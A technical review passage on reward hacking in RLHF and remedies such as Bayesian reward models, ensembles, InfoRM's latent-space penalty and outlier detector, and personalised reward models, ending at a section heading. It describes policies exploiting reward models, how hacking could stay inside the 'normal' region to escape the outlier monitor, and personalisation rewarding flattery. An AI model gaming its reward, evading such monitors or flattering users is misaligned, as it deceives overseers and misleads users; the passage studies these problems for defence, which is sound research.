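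Cai and colleagues interpret their results as a reduction in reward hacking, but they didn't test whether quality falls when a policy optimises the reward for longer. Their reward layer produces a standard deviation for every step, but fine-tuning maximises only the mean, so a reply with a very uncertain score counts as much as one with a well-supported score.

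## Can probabilistic reward models reduce reward hacking?

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, which doesn't show whether the model has learned from thousands of similar comparisons or from none. Fine-tuning then trains the policy to produce replies with high scores. Some of those replies are good, but the reward model overrates others. A policy that learns to produce the overrated replies is reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers didn't want.

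A few unreliable scores can determine the result of this search. Suppose 1,000 replies to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on 990 familiar replies and 2 on ten unfamiliar ones. The reply with the highest score will be one of the ten about 98% of the time, and its score will overstate its quality by about 3 points. Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem in best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the choice depends more on the extreme tail of the scores, where they can overstate quality most.

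*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of reward hacking in RLHF. When asked to name a company that gives back to its community, an over-trained policy replied with a long string of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model used in training scored this text 7.1, while a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored it −0.9.

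GRPO can make a wrong score more harmful because it compares each score with the average of its group. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy writes four replies to a request for a brief tip. A good reply scores 8.0, a long and repetitive one scores 20.0, and the group average is 9.0. After rescaling, the repetitive reply has an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15, so training makes the good reply less likely.

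Researchers have tried two probabilistic ways to reduce reward hacking. One estimates how uncertain each score is and lowers the scores that are uncertain. The other compresses each reply before scoring it, so that the score depends on fewer features that a policy could exploit.

### A posterior over the score

A Bayesian reward model has a posterior over its own weights, which implies a posterior over the score of every reply. Yang and colleagues obtain one from an ordinary reward model with the Laplace approximation:

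1. They train the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the language model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.
2. They measure how sharply the log posterior falls as the trained weights move away from their best values.
3. They approximate the posterior with a Gaussian centred on those values. It is narrow in directions where the log posterior falls sharply and wide where it falls gently.
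4. They treat the score as a linear function of the weights near the centre. Each score then has a Gaussian posterior whose mean is the ordinary score and whose variance is $g^\top \Sigma g$, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance from step 3.

Variational inference would search for the closest Gaussian, whereas the Laplace approximation takes its width from the curvature at one point.

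Suppose a reward model computes a weighted sum of two features: how directly a reply answers the question and how much jargon it contains. The training comparisons varied widely in directness but hardly at all in jargon, so the weight on jargon is much less certain. The weight on directness is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the weight on jargon is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 1. A plain reply with 2 units of directness and no jargon scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A second reply with 1 unit of directness and 2 of jargon scores 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2.0.

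The jargon-filled reply initially has the higher score. Yang and colleagues subtract k standard deviations from each score, and at k = 1 the plain reply scores 1.8 and the jargon-filled reply 0.5. The plain reply ranks higher once k exceeds about 0.28. They also try subtracting k times the variance, which is more sensitive to the scale of the scores because doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance.

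Yang and colleagues tested the penalties with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a reward model of 70 million. The gold model, with 7 billion, labelled the training comparisons and scored the results. They drew 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and applied best-of-n sampling. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. Both penalties improved it considerably, and the variance penalty perhaps did slightly better. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method also works in RLHF, but their results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

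### Why Bayes' rule doesn't supply the penalty

If the posterior is correct, choosing the reply with the highest average score under it gives the best quality on average. A penalty for uncertainty therefore needs another justification, such as an aversion to very bad replies or distrust of the posterior.

Control as inference, applied directly, gives a bonus instead. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, make the reward r a random variable with posterior p(r) and average the probability of optimality, exp(r/β), over it. The result is the same as using the score:

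$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The second equality holds for a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. This is optimistic in the same way as K-learning, but ordinary fine-tuning collects no new human judgements, so nothing corrects an inflated score.

To get a penalty, Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, at a cost that grows with the KL divergence between them:

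$$\tilde r_{\text{rob}} = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

The last equality again assumes a Gaussian. The three rules give these scores for the two replies in the example:

| Rule, at β = 1 | Plain reply | Jargon-filled reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| Control as inference | 2.02 | 4.50 |
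| Adversary | 1.98 | 0.50 |

Hahami and colleagues present 1/(2β) as a principled default for the weight on the variance. But they set the adversary's β equal to the KL coefficient only for simplicity, and acknowledge that the two have different roles. The default looks extreme when β is small. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, it would subtract 500 times the variance and lower even the plain reply's score by 20 points. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether the default works.

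### Reward ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several reward models with different random seeds and measuring how much they disagree. In 2024, Thomas Coste and others compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that the first two are limits of the adversary's formula, as β becomes very large or approaches zero. The third is the Gaussian version with a freely chosen weight on the variance.

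The Gaussian version can fail if the members' scores form two clusters. Suppose eight of ten members score a reply at 3 and the other two score it at −2. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4.

| β | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18.00 |

The last value is far below the score of any member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. However, a variance estimated from five members is also typically off by about 71%.

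In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ensembles did much better than a single reward model, and adding Laplace uncertainty to each member improved them further. The two methods can therefore complement each other, but combining them requires training and running several models.

### Other uncertainty estimates

To avoid the extra computation of an ensemble, Pan and colleagues train one reward model to output a range of quantiles of the reward. The median serves as the score, and the interval between an upper and a lower quantile measures uncertainty. They widen the intervals on held-out examples until they contain the recorded reward in a chosen proportion of cases, such as 90%. During GRPO, they treat the width of each interval as noise and give uncertain replies less influence on the policy. They report better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference data sets.

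This uncertainty differs from that of a Bayesian posterior. The quantiles describe how much rewards vary among similar replies, and training does not ensure that the quantiles spread out for a reply unlike any the model has seen.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the weight of a reward based on both the reward model's uncertainty and disagreement among annotators. It reports 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in gridworlds, which are much simpler than language tasks. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses variational inference to estimate a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations, so a developer can adapt the reward model while it is in use.

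### Compressing the reply before scoring it

A reward model can also be confidently wrong because it has learned to reward something irrelevant, such as length. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to remove irrelevant information before scoring a reply. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a list of 128 or 256 numbers and scores the list.

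The method relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let X be a pair of replies, Y the record of which one the rater preferred, and S the compressed version of the pair. InfoRM aims to maximise:

$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

The first term rewards keeping information that predicts preferences, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises keeping any other information about the replies. Neither term is practical to compute for real text, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound, which they derive in three steps.

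First, S depends only on the replies, so I(X; S | Y) equals I(X; S) − I(S; Y). I(X; S | Y) is therefore at most I(X; S), so we can replace it with I(X; S) in the bound.

Second, a decoder q(y | s) predicts the preference from the compressed replies. The true conditional distribution would predict at least as well on average, and the difference is a KL divergence. Leaving out a constant for the overall uncertainty about Y, this gives:

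$$I(S;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid s)]$$

Third, I(X; S) is the average KL divergence from the encoder's distribution p(s | x) to the overall distribution of s. That overall distribution is unknown, and putting a standard Gaussian ψ in its place can only increase the average:

$$I(X;S) \le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(s \mid x) \,\|\, \psi(s))\big]$$

Together with the Bradley–Terry model, these bounds give the training objective for a preferred reply $x^w$ and a rejected reply $x^l$:

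$$\log \sigma\big(g(s^w) - g(s^l)\big) - \lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(s \mid x^w) \,\|\, \psi) + \mathrm{KL}(p(s \mid x^l) \,\|\, \psi)\big]$$

Here g turns a compressed reply into a score. The objective has the same form as the ELBO. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the compressed reply, so the algorithm can use the reparameterisation trick.

The penalty increases with each detail the encoder keeps. A number that is pure noise adds nothing to it. A number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 carries precise information and has a KL divergence of 2.31, so at λ = 0.1 it adds 0.23 per reply. The encoder should keep that number only if doing so reduces the preference prediction loss by more than 0.23 per reply.

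But the bottleneck keeps any feature that predicts preferences well enough, whether or not it is a good reason for a preference. Suppose length is unrelated to the other features and λ = 0.1. If the longer reply wins 55% of comparisons, storing length improves prediction by less than the penalty for storing it, so the encoder should drop it. If the longer reply wins 73%, the improvement exceeds the penalty, so the encoder should keep length even if raters prefer long replies for no good reason. The method should therefore remove weak accidental patterns in the data, but not a strong bias shared by the raters.

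InfoRM reduced length bias in practice. Policies based on Llama 2 wrote substantially shorter replies when trained with InfoRM than with a standard reward model. InfoRM also predicted preferences more accurately on four benchmarks that differed from its training data, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points across four language models. On data similar to its training data, the two reward models had similar accuracy in most cases.

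### The latent-space penalty

Miao and colleagues noticed that hacked replies tended to lie far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's compressed space. They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - m)^\top C^{-1} (s - m)}$$

Here m and C are the mean and covariance of the compressed replies from the reference model. This distance accounts for how much replies usually vary in each direction. If replies have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a reply 2 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 2, while one 0.5 units from the mean in the second has a distance of 5. In a test with Llama 2, straight-line distance didn't clearly separate hacked replies from normal ones.

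The method subtracts a multiple of D from the score during reinforcement learning. This lets the policy use unusual words as long as the compressed reply remains similar to familiar replies, whereas a KL penalty discourages unlikely words whatever they mean.

The penalty is closely related to the first remedy. If the score is a linear function of the compressed reply, assuming the worst plausible weights gives the ordinary score minus a multiple of a distance like D. If the uncertainty about the weights has the corresponding shape, that distance is also proportional to the standard deviation of the score. Miao and colleagues call their penalty equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, but their proof assumes a linear reward and comparisons drawn from the reference model, and they add the mean m to the formula separately. InfoRM's scoring network isn't linear, so the result is better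 understood as a motivation for the penalty than as a guarantee.

### The outlier statistic

The same distance can also be used to detect reward hacking during training. If the reference replies follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Miao and colleagues flag a reply if, under this assumption, fewer than 1% of reference replies would be as far away. With 128 dimensions, the cut-off is a distance of about 13, while a typical distance is 11.3. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's replies that fall beyond the cut-off.

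With a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used the MOP to choose settings for InfoRM. It rose when λ was below 0.1 and stayed low when λ was 0.1 or more. They also stopped training with the standard reward model when the MOP indicated hacking, which gave better replies on two sets of prompts than training with a KL penalty.

These results suggest that the statistic is useful, but they don't establish how accurately it detects hacking. The evidence in the main text is mostly plots in which hacked replies lie apart from the rest. It doesn't include the share of hacked replies the test catches or the share of good replies it flags by mistake. The separation also depends on InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's internal representation didn't reliably correspond to hacking.

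GPT-4 decided which replies counted as hacked, and its instructions told it to look for severe repetition, needless refusal and straying from the question. Replies with these faults look unusual almost by definition, so the experiment shows little about fluent replies that are flattering or persuasively wrong.

### How well the trained policies did

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using PPO, with reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 also served as the judge, comparing each pair of replies once in each order. The table shows how often InfoRM with the latent-space penalty won and lost. The remaining comparisons were ties.

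| Model | Against standard reward with KL penalty: helpfulness | The same: harmlessness | Against InfoRM with KL penalty: helpfulness | The same: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66% / 10% | 43% / 16% | 57% / 13% | 30% / 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71% / 7% | 42% / 19% | 62% / 17% | 32% / 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% / 9% | 45% / 20% | 51% / 16% | 33% / 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% / 11% | 34% / 27% | 51% / 17% | 32% / 28% |

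The combination won every comparison, but its lead over InfoRM with a KL penalty was small on harmlessness. InfoRM without either penalty was less reliable. On harmlessness prompts, it lost to a standard reward model with a KL penalty for two of the four models, including Qwen, where it won 30% of comparisons and lost 38%.

The latent-space penalty helped most where InfoRM still showed signs of hacking. With Llama 2, InfoRM plus the penalty won 39% and lost 16% of harmlessness comparisons against InfoRM alone, but won only 28% and lost 24% on helpfulness. InfoRM's replies with Llama 2 were shorter, so a judge's preference for longer replies wouldn't explain its success there.

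InfoRM with the latent-space penalty also beat every ensemble, winning between 36% and 66% of comparisons and losing between 8% and 23%. These comparisons also suggest indirectly that pessimistic scoring had no consistent advantage over averaging. The ensemble that used the lowest score was the hardest to beat for both Llama models, but for Mistral and Qwen it was the plain average, which doesn't penalise disagreement.

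### Is the uncertainty right for unfamiliar replies?

A penalty can help only if the estimated uncertainty rises where the score becomes unreliable. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty changed in the right direction, growing as best-of-n sampling selected more extreme replies. They didn't report how often the gold score fell inside the predicted range, so the uncertainty estimates could still have been much too small or too large. If every estimate is wrong by the same factor, a suitable k compensates, so subtracting k standard deviations can partly hide the error.

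The Laplace method also depends on how the network represents a reply. If a strange reply produces nearly the same internal features as a familiar one, its score will have a small variance.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles and Bayesian reward models by their accuracy and calibration. It calls a prediction confident if the two replies' score ranges don't overlap. In the earlier example, one standard deviation gives the plain reply a range of 1.8 to 2.2 and the jargon-filled reply a range of 0.5 to 4.5. These ranges overlap, so the prediction is not confident. Under them, the jargon-filled reply could win anywhere from 15% to 94% of comparisons. A calibrated model may give a range this wide, but such a range is little help in choosing between the replies, so *RewardUQ* also gives models credit for being confident when they are right.

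*RewardUQ* found that the size of the reward model and the model from which its training starts had the largest effects. It concludes that much earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. The choice between a Bayesian method and an ensemble may therefore matter less than the quality of the underlying model. However, the paper's metrics compare predictions with recorded preferences, so they don't show what happens when a policy is trained against the reward model and can exploit its mistakes.

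Pan and colleagues guarantee that their intervals contain the true reward as often as intended if new replies and the held-out examples come from the same distribution. Fine-tuning breaks this condition because it changes which replies the policy produces. The guarantee is therefore weakest late in training, when reward hacking is most likely.

The comparisons can also cause poor calibration. Hahami and colleagues point out that preferences held with 51% and 99% confidence usually receive the same label. They suggest recording confidence and training on the squared difference between predicted and recorded probabilities.

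### Do all the members share the same error?

The reward models in an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons. If raters prefer confident answers whether or not they are true, every model can learn this preference. Ten models might then give a confident falsehood an average score of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a penalty on disagreement would hardly change the score. A Bayesian posterior has the same weakness, since more comparisons with the same bias concentrate the posterior on the wrong reward.

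According to Yang and colleagues, Jacob Eisenstein and others found in 2023 that a policy could exploit all the members of an ensemble of reward models at once. Hahami and colleagues say that using the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

Making an ensemble's members more different from each other should help. Yang and colleagues report that in a study by Shun Zhang and others, ensembles with separate LoRA weights worked about as well as ensembles of full models in best-of-n sampling. Ensembles that shared everything except the last layer gave only limited improvements. Another group added a term to the training objective to make LoRA members more diverse. But different weights don't correct errors in the data. To correct those, developers would need different raters, different kinds of evidence or a way to check the answers.

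### Can a policy hack without leaving the normal region?

The latent-space penalty discourages unusual replies, but a policy can still exploit errors in the scores of ordinary ones. In the earlier example of the expert and the flatterer, 10% of the reference model's replies were flattering, so such replies would probably not count as outliers. If fine-tuning raised their share to 100%, each reply could still look normal, and the MOP could stay low despite the large change in the policy. A test that compared the whole distribution of replies before and after training would be more likely to detect this change.

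Miao and colleagues' results are only indirect evidence on this question. They report a low MOP for policies trained with the latent-space penalty, but that penalty directly reduces the distance from which the MOP is calculated. The MOP would therefore fall whether the policy stopped hacking or found hacks that the distance doesn't register. GPT-4 also found fewer hacked replies, which is more independent evidence, but it was looking for the same three conspicuous faults.

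The win rates are more informative because they measure overall quality. With a standard reward model, the win rate against the original model fell late in training, and InfoRM with the latent-space penalty largely prevented this decline. A hack that reduced quality in a way GPT-4 could recognise should have lowered the win rate, but one that also misled GPT-4 would have counted as an improvement. The main experiments don't test for this second kind, which would require people with enough time and expertise to check replies that score well and look normal.

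## How can a reward model represent people who disagree?

The reward models described so far pool many people's comparisons as if everyone had the same values. Suppose half of users prefer detailed replies by two points of reward and the other half prefer concise ones by the same amount. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks the detailed reply 88% of the time and the second group 12%. The pooled data then show an even split, so the best-fitting single reward gives both replies the same score. It wrongly predicts that users have no preference, and collecting more data doesn't correct the error.

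If one group is larger, the reply it prefers gets the higher reward. With a 70/30 split, the detailed reply wins 65% of comparisons and scores 0.63 points higher, so a policy that maximises this reward gives everyone detailed replies.

A single reward doesn't average people's rewards correctly. Suppose 90% of people prefer reply A to reply B by half a point of reward, and 10% prefer B by ten points. B's average reward is 0.55 points higher. But a person can only pick one reply per comparison, however strongly they feel, so A wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score.

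### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give the reward model an extra input that describes the person. This input is a hidden vector z, a list of numbers that the method has to infer. The probability that this person prefers A to B is:

$$P(A \succ B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(A,z) - r(B,z)\big)$$

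The training data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but the method needs no names or demographic details. Fitting r directly would mean averaging over every possible z, so variational preference learning (VPL) trains an encoder q to estimate z from a small set of one person's comparisons, $D_h$. Both networks maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\Big[\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log \sigma(r(y^+,z) - r(y^-,z))\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h) \,\|\, p(z)\big)\Big]$$

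Here h is a person, y⁺ and y⁻ are the replies that person preferred and rejected, and p(z) is a Gaussian prior. At λ = 1 this is an ELBO. One training step works as follows:

1. The encoder reads several comparisons from one person and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in z.
2. The algorithm draws z with the reparameterisation trick.
3. The reward model scores a pair of replies that the same person compared, using z as an extra input.
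4. Both networks take a gradient step on the objective.

A new person answers a few comparisons, and the encoder uses the answers to estimate their z. The reward model can then use this z without retraining, as can a policy trained to accept it. In the example with two equal groups, one choice of a detailed reply should raise the probability that the person belongs to the first group from 50% to 88%, and a second should raise it to 98%. A comparison on which the groups agree would leave the probability at 50%. As with requests for demonstrations, the system can ask fewer questions by choosing the most informative ones. In a simulated control task, Poddar and colleagues needed about half as many questions when they chose them this way.

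They also found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different people, which made it hard to train one policy for all of them. They therefore replaced each reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that state to others in the data. This probability is always between 0 and 1.

### Experiments with simulated people

In one control task, an agent moves through a maze to whichever of two goals the user prefers. With a single reward for all users, the agent went to the wrong place for both kinds of user, while with VPL it did about as well as an agent that was told the goal. In another task, a robot puts a bowl in one of five places. Most of the five simulated users liked the desk best, so the single reward favoured the desk for everyone, while VPL recovered each user's ranking. VPL also did better than the alternatives with ten goals in the maze and with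 100 simulated users in the bowl task.

Poddar and colleagues built two language data sets. In Pets, two simulated users agree that birds are the best pet and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. The other, UltraFeedback-P, uses existing ratings of replies. Its two-user version has one user who always prefers the more helpful reply and one who always prefers the more honest reply, with about 4,000 comparisons each. The four-user version adds a user who cares about following instructions and one who cares about truthfulness, with about 7,500 comparisons each. The encoder received one to four comparisons in Pets and two to eight in UltraFeedback-P. The table shows how often each reward model predicted the user's choice.

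| Data and language model | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats against dogs only, GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs, GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

VPL still did better than a single reward when a quarter of the answers given to the encoder were wrong. With only one kind of user, the two methods were equally accurate, at about 77%.

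These tests were favourable to VPL. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all the UltraFeedback-P users agreed, and they drew the encoder's comparisons from a fixed set of 100 or 16. They also set λ to 0 for UltraFeedback-P, which removes the KL term from the objective, so nothing makes the encoder's uncertainty resemble a posterior. The language experiments tested the reward models but didn't use them to fine-tune a policy.

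### Posterior collapse

VPL works only if the reward model uses z. In posterior collapse, the encoder gives nearly the same output for everyone, the predicted reward doesn't depend on z, and VPL learns a single reward function for all users.

The KL term can cause this. In the example with two equal groups, knowing a person's group reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.37 per comparison. But if z records the group with certainty, the KL divergence from an even prior is 0.69. At λ = 1, with the KL term counted once per person, recording the group this way lowers the total loss only when there are at least three comparisons per person, because knowing the group reduces the comparison loss by 0.66 over two comparisons and 0.98 over three. Recording a less certain guess gives a smaller KL divergence, but the encoder must first learn to make useful guesses.

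Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found collapse at values of λ so small that this cost is negligible. With two users, VPL collapsed at λ = 0.0000003 but not at a value ten times larger, so reducing the penalty doesn't reliably prevent collapse. They suggest that collapse happens because noisy comparisons make the encoder's early output unreliable, while the reward model can already predict many choices from the prompt and reply. The reward model therefore learns to ignore z, which leaves the encoder with little to learn from.

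Two tests detect collapse. The first reverses every choice a person made, which creates an imaginary person with the opposite tastes. If the encoder's output stays the same, the encoder is ignoring the choices. In a model that worked on Pets, reversing the choices flipped the sign of the mean of z and left the variance almost unchanged. The second test measures the share of numbers in z that are "active units", meaning that their means vary noticeably between people.

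Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) makes three changes to VPL. The first adds a penalty that encourages the pattern seen in the working model:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and log variance of z, and "swap" marks their values after reversing the choices. The first term is 1 if reversing the choices has no effect and 0 if it turns μ into −μ. The weight η is 0.1 in most experiments.

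The second change transforms the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution through a series of shifts and rescalings. The shifts use only information that changes sign when the choices are reversed, and the rescalings use only information that stays the same. The third change lets z adjust how strongly each feature of a reply counts, whereas VPL adds z to the reward model's input.

With Llama 3.1 8B and λ = 0.000003, the results were:

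| Data | Single reward, accuracy | VPL, accuracy | VPL, active units | SPL, accuracy | SPL, active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-P, two users | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

The strongest evidence for SPL is its five-point improvement on the four-user data, where VPL collapsed completely. On the two-user data, 91% of VPL's units were active, yet VPL was no more accurate than a single reward. Active units show that z varies, but z could vary with the topics of the comparisons, for example, and carry little information about the person's tastes.

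These accuracies can't be compared with those in the earlier table. If two equally common users disagree on every pair, no single reward can predict more than half of their choices correctly. A single reward scored about 50% on the two-user data in the earlier experiments and 62% here, so the two tests must have used different mixes of pairs.

Kim and Kim also tested SPL with parts removed on the four-user data. Leaving out the swap penalty lowered accuracy by 0.1 points with the 8-billion-parameter model, but by 3 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. The flexible distribution seems to matter more consistently, since no version without it got above 57.2% accuracy with the larger model.

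### Does it work for real people?

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) independently tested VPL on real people. Their data came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's preferences about chatbots. The median number of comparisons per person was 7 in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. They kept only pairs of responses on which five language models acting as judges strongly disagreed.

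| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Single reward | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Single reward with written personas | 69.0% | 67.3% | 61.5% | 63.1% |

VPL was less accurate than a single reward in every case, so a developer with this data would have done better to train one reward for everyone. However, the single reward had the advantage of learning from the full data sets, including people with too few comparisons for VPL, so the results don't show that personalisation itself is harmful.

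The personas in the last row come from Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe. A language model generates possible reasons for a person's choices, the method keeps those that best predict the person's other choices, and the model summarises them in a short description. Adding the descriptions to a fine-tuned reward model made little difference. They helped more when a language model judged replies without fine-tuning. The descriptions and examples of the person's past choices together raised the 8B model's accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM. A person can also read and correct a written description, which isn't possible with a hidden vector.

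### Keeping comparisons private

Comparisons can reveal someone's political or personal views. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL so that comparisons stay on each person's device. Each device trains on its own data and sends a server its updated parameters and a summary of its z. Because each device has few comparisons, the KL term can easily outweigh the benefit of using z, which makes posterior collapse more likely.

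Koo and colleagues replace the Gaussian prior with a weighted mixture of other clients' distributions. Each client learns the weights, so it can draw on people with similar tastes. The server also sorts clients into clusters. An extra loss pulls each client's z towards its cluster's reference point and keeps the reference points at right angles to each other.

In their experiments, half of the simulated clients had only comparisons about helpfulness and half had only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned model's replies with those of a fixed baseline. With Gemma 2B, the fine-tuned model won this often:

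| Method | Helpfulness, 10 clients | Harmlessness, 10 clients | Helpfulness, 100 clients | Harmlessness, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone (federated DPO) | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Federated VPL | 66.8% | 89.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| With the new prior and loss | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

In a separate test, the new method did almost as well for clients it hadn't trained on, with win rates of 63% for helpfulness and 91% for harmlessness. Federated VPL's win rates fell to 49% and 75%. The new method also still outperformed a single shared reward by a wide margin when one group made up 80% of clients.

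However, Koo and colleagues set the number of clusters to two, the number of groups they had created. The two groups also judged different sets of replies, so they never gave opposite answers to the same comparison. This means z can separate the groups just by encoding which kind of data a client has.

### When people must share a decision

Knowing what each person wants is enough when each gets their own reply, but not when one decision affects several people. Poddar and colleagues write that their work "does not aim to reconcile the diversity" of preferences, and none of the experiments above includes a shared decision.

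Suppose three housemates share the robot that puts away the bowl, and a perfect model gives these scores:

| Place | First housemate | Second housemate | Third housemate | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Table | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Shelf | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

A rule that maximises the total would choose the desk, while one that protects the least satisfied person would choose the table. Estimating z more accurately wouldn't show which rule is fairer. Vincent Conitzer and others have proposed using social choice theory, which studies rules for collective decisions.

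Adding up scores also assumes that a point represents the same strength of preference for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who chooses consistently appears to have stronger preferences than someone whose choices vary. A careful person could therefore count for more in the total than a distracted one who cares just as much. Putting scores on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't remove this problem, because the scores still come from the same choice probabilities.

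A user's wishes can also conflict with the interests of people outside the conversation. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that a personalised model could align with adversarial users. They suggest letting designers exclude some topics from personalisation, or using the model to detect unusual users and replies that users disagree about, but they test neither idea. Koo and colleagues say that modelling harmlessness explicitly reduces the risk of reinforcing harmful biases. In their experiment, though, harmlessness is just what half the clients prefer, and nothing in the method justifies imposing it on the other half.

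### Does personalisation reward flattery?

People may prefer replies that agree with them, and a reward model fitted to one person's choices can learn that preference. Pooling many people's choices sometimes prevents this. Suppose every reader gives half a point to a true reply and one point to a reply that agrees with their own opinion, and half of them believe a certain false claim. Believers prefer a reply that repeats the claim by half a point, and everyone else prefers a correction by 1.5 points. The correction wins 60% of comparisons in the pooled data, so a single reward ranks it first. An accurate personalised reward would favour the false claim for those who already believe it.

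A single reward pooled across people can encourage flattery too. Pooling cancels the reward for telling people what they want to hear only when they want to hear different things, and nearly everyone likes praise.

Ryan and colleagues expect personalisation to make flattery worse, Poddar and colleagues list it as a risk, and Koo and colleagues warn of "filter bubbles". None of them measured the effect, and their accuracy scores wouldn't reveal it, because correctly predicting that someone prefers a flattering reply counts as a success. The two-user version of UltraFeedback-P has a similar problem. It keeps only pairs on which the helpfulness and honesty users disagree, so the "correct" answer for the helpfulness user is always the less honest reply.

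As with biases that all raters share, a penalty for uncertain scores wouldn't prevent this. Researchers could test for the problem directly by recruiting people with known mistaken beliefs, fine-tuning one policy on a personalised reward and another on a single reward, and comparing how often each policy corrects those beliefs.

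## Can the objective of a trained language model be inferred from its outputs?

Auditors can also apply inverse reinforcement learning to a trained model by collecting its outputs and looking for a reward function that would explain them. Developers usually know which reward they used in fine-tuning, but not what the model learned from it, and outsiders often know neither. The right reward function would help both groups predict what the model will do in new situations.

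Before looking for a system's objective, though, the auditor should ask whether "having an objective" is a useful description of the system at all.

### Agents and devices

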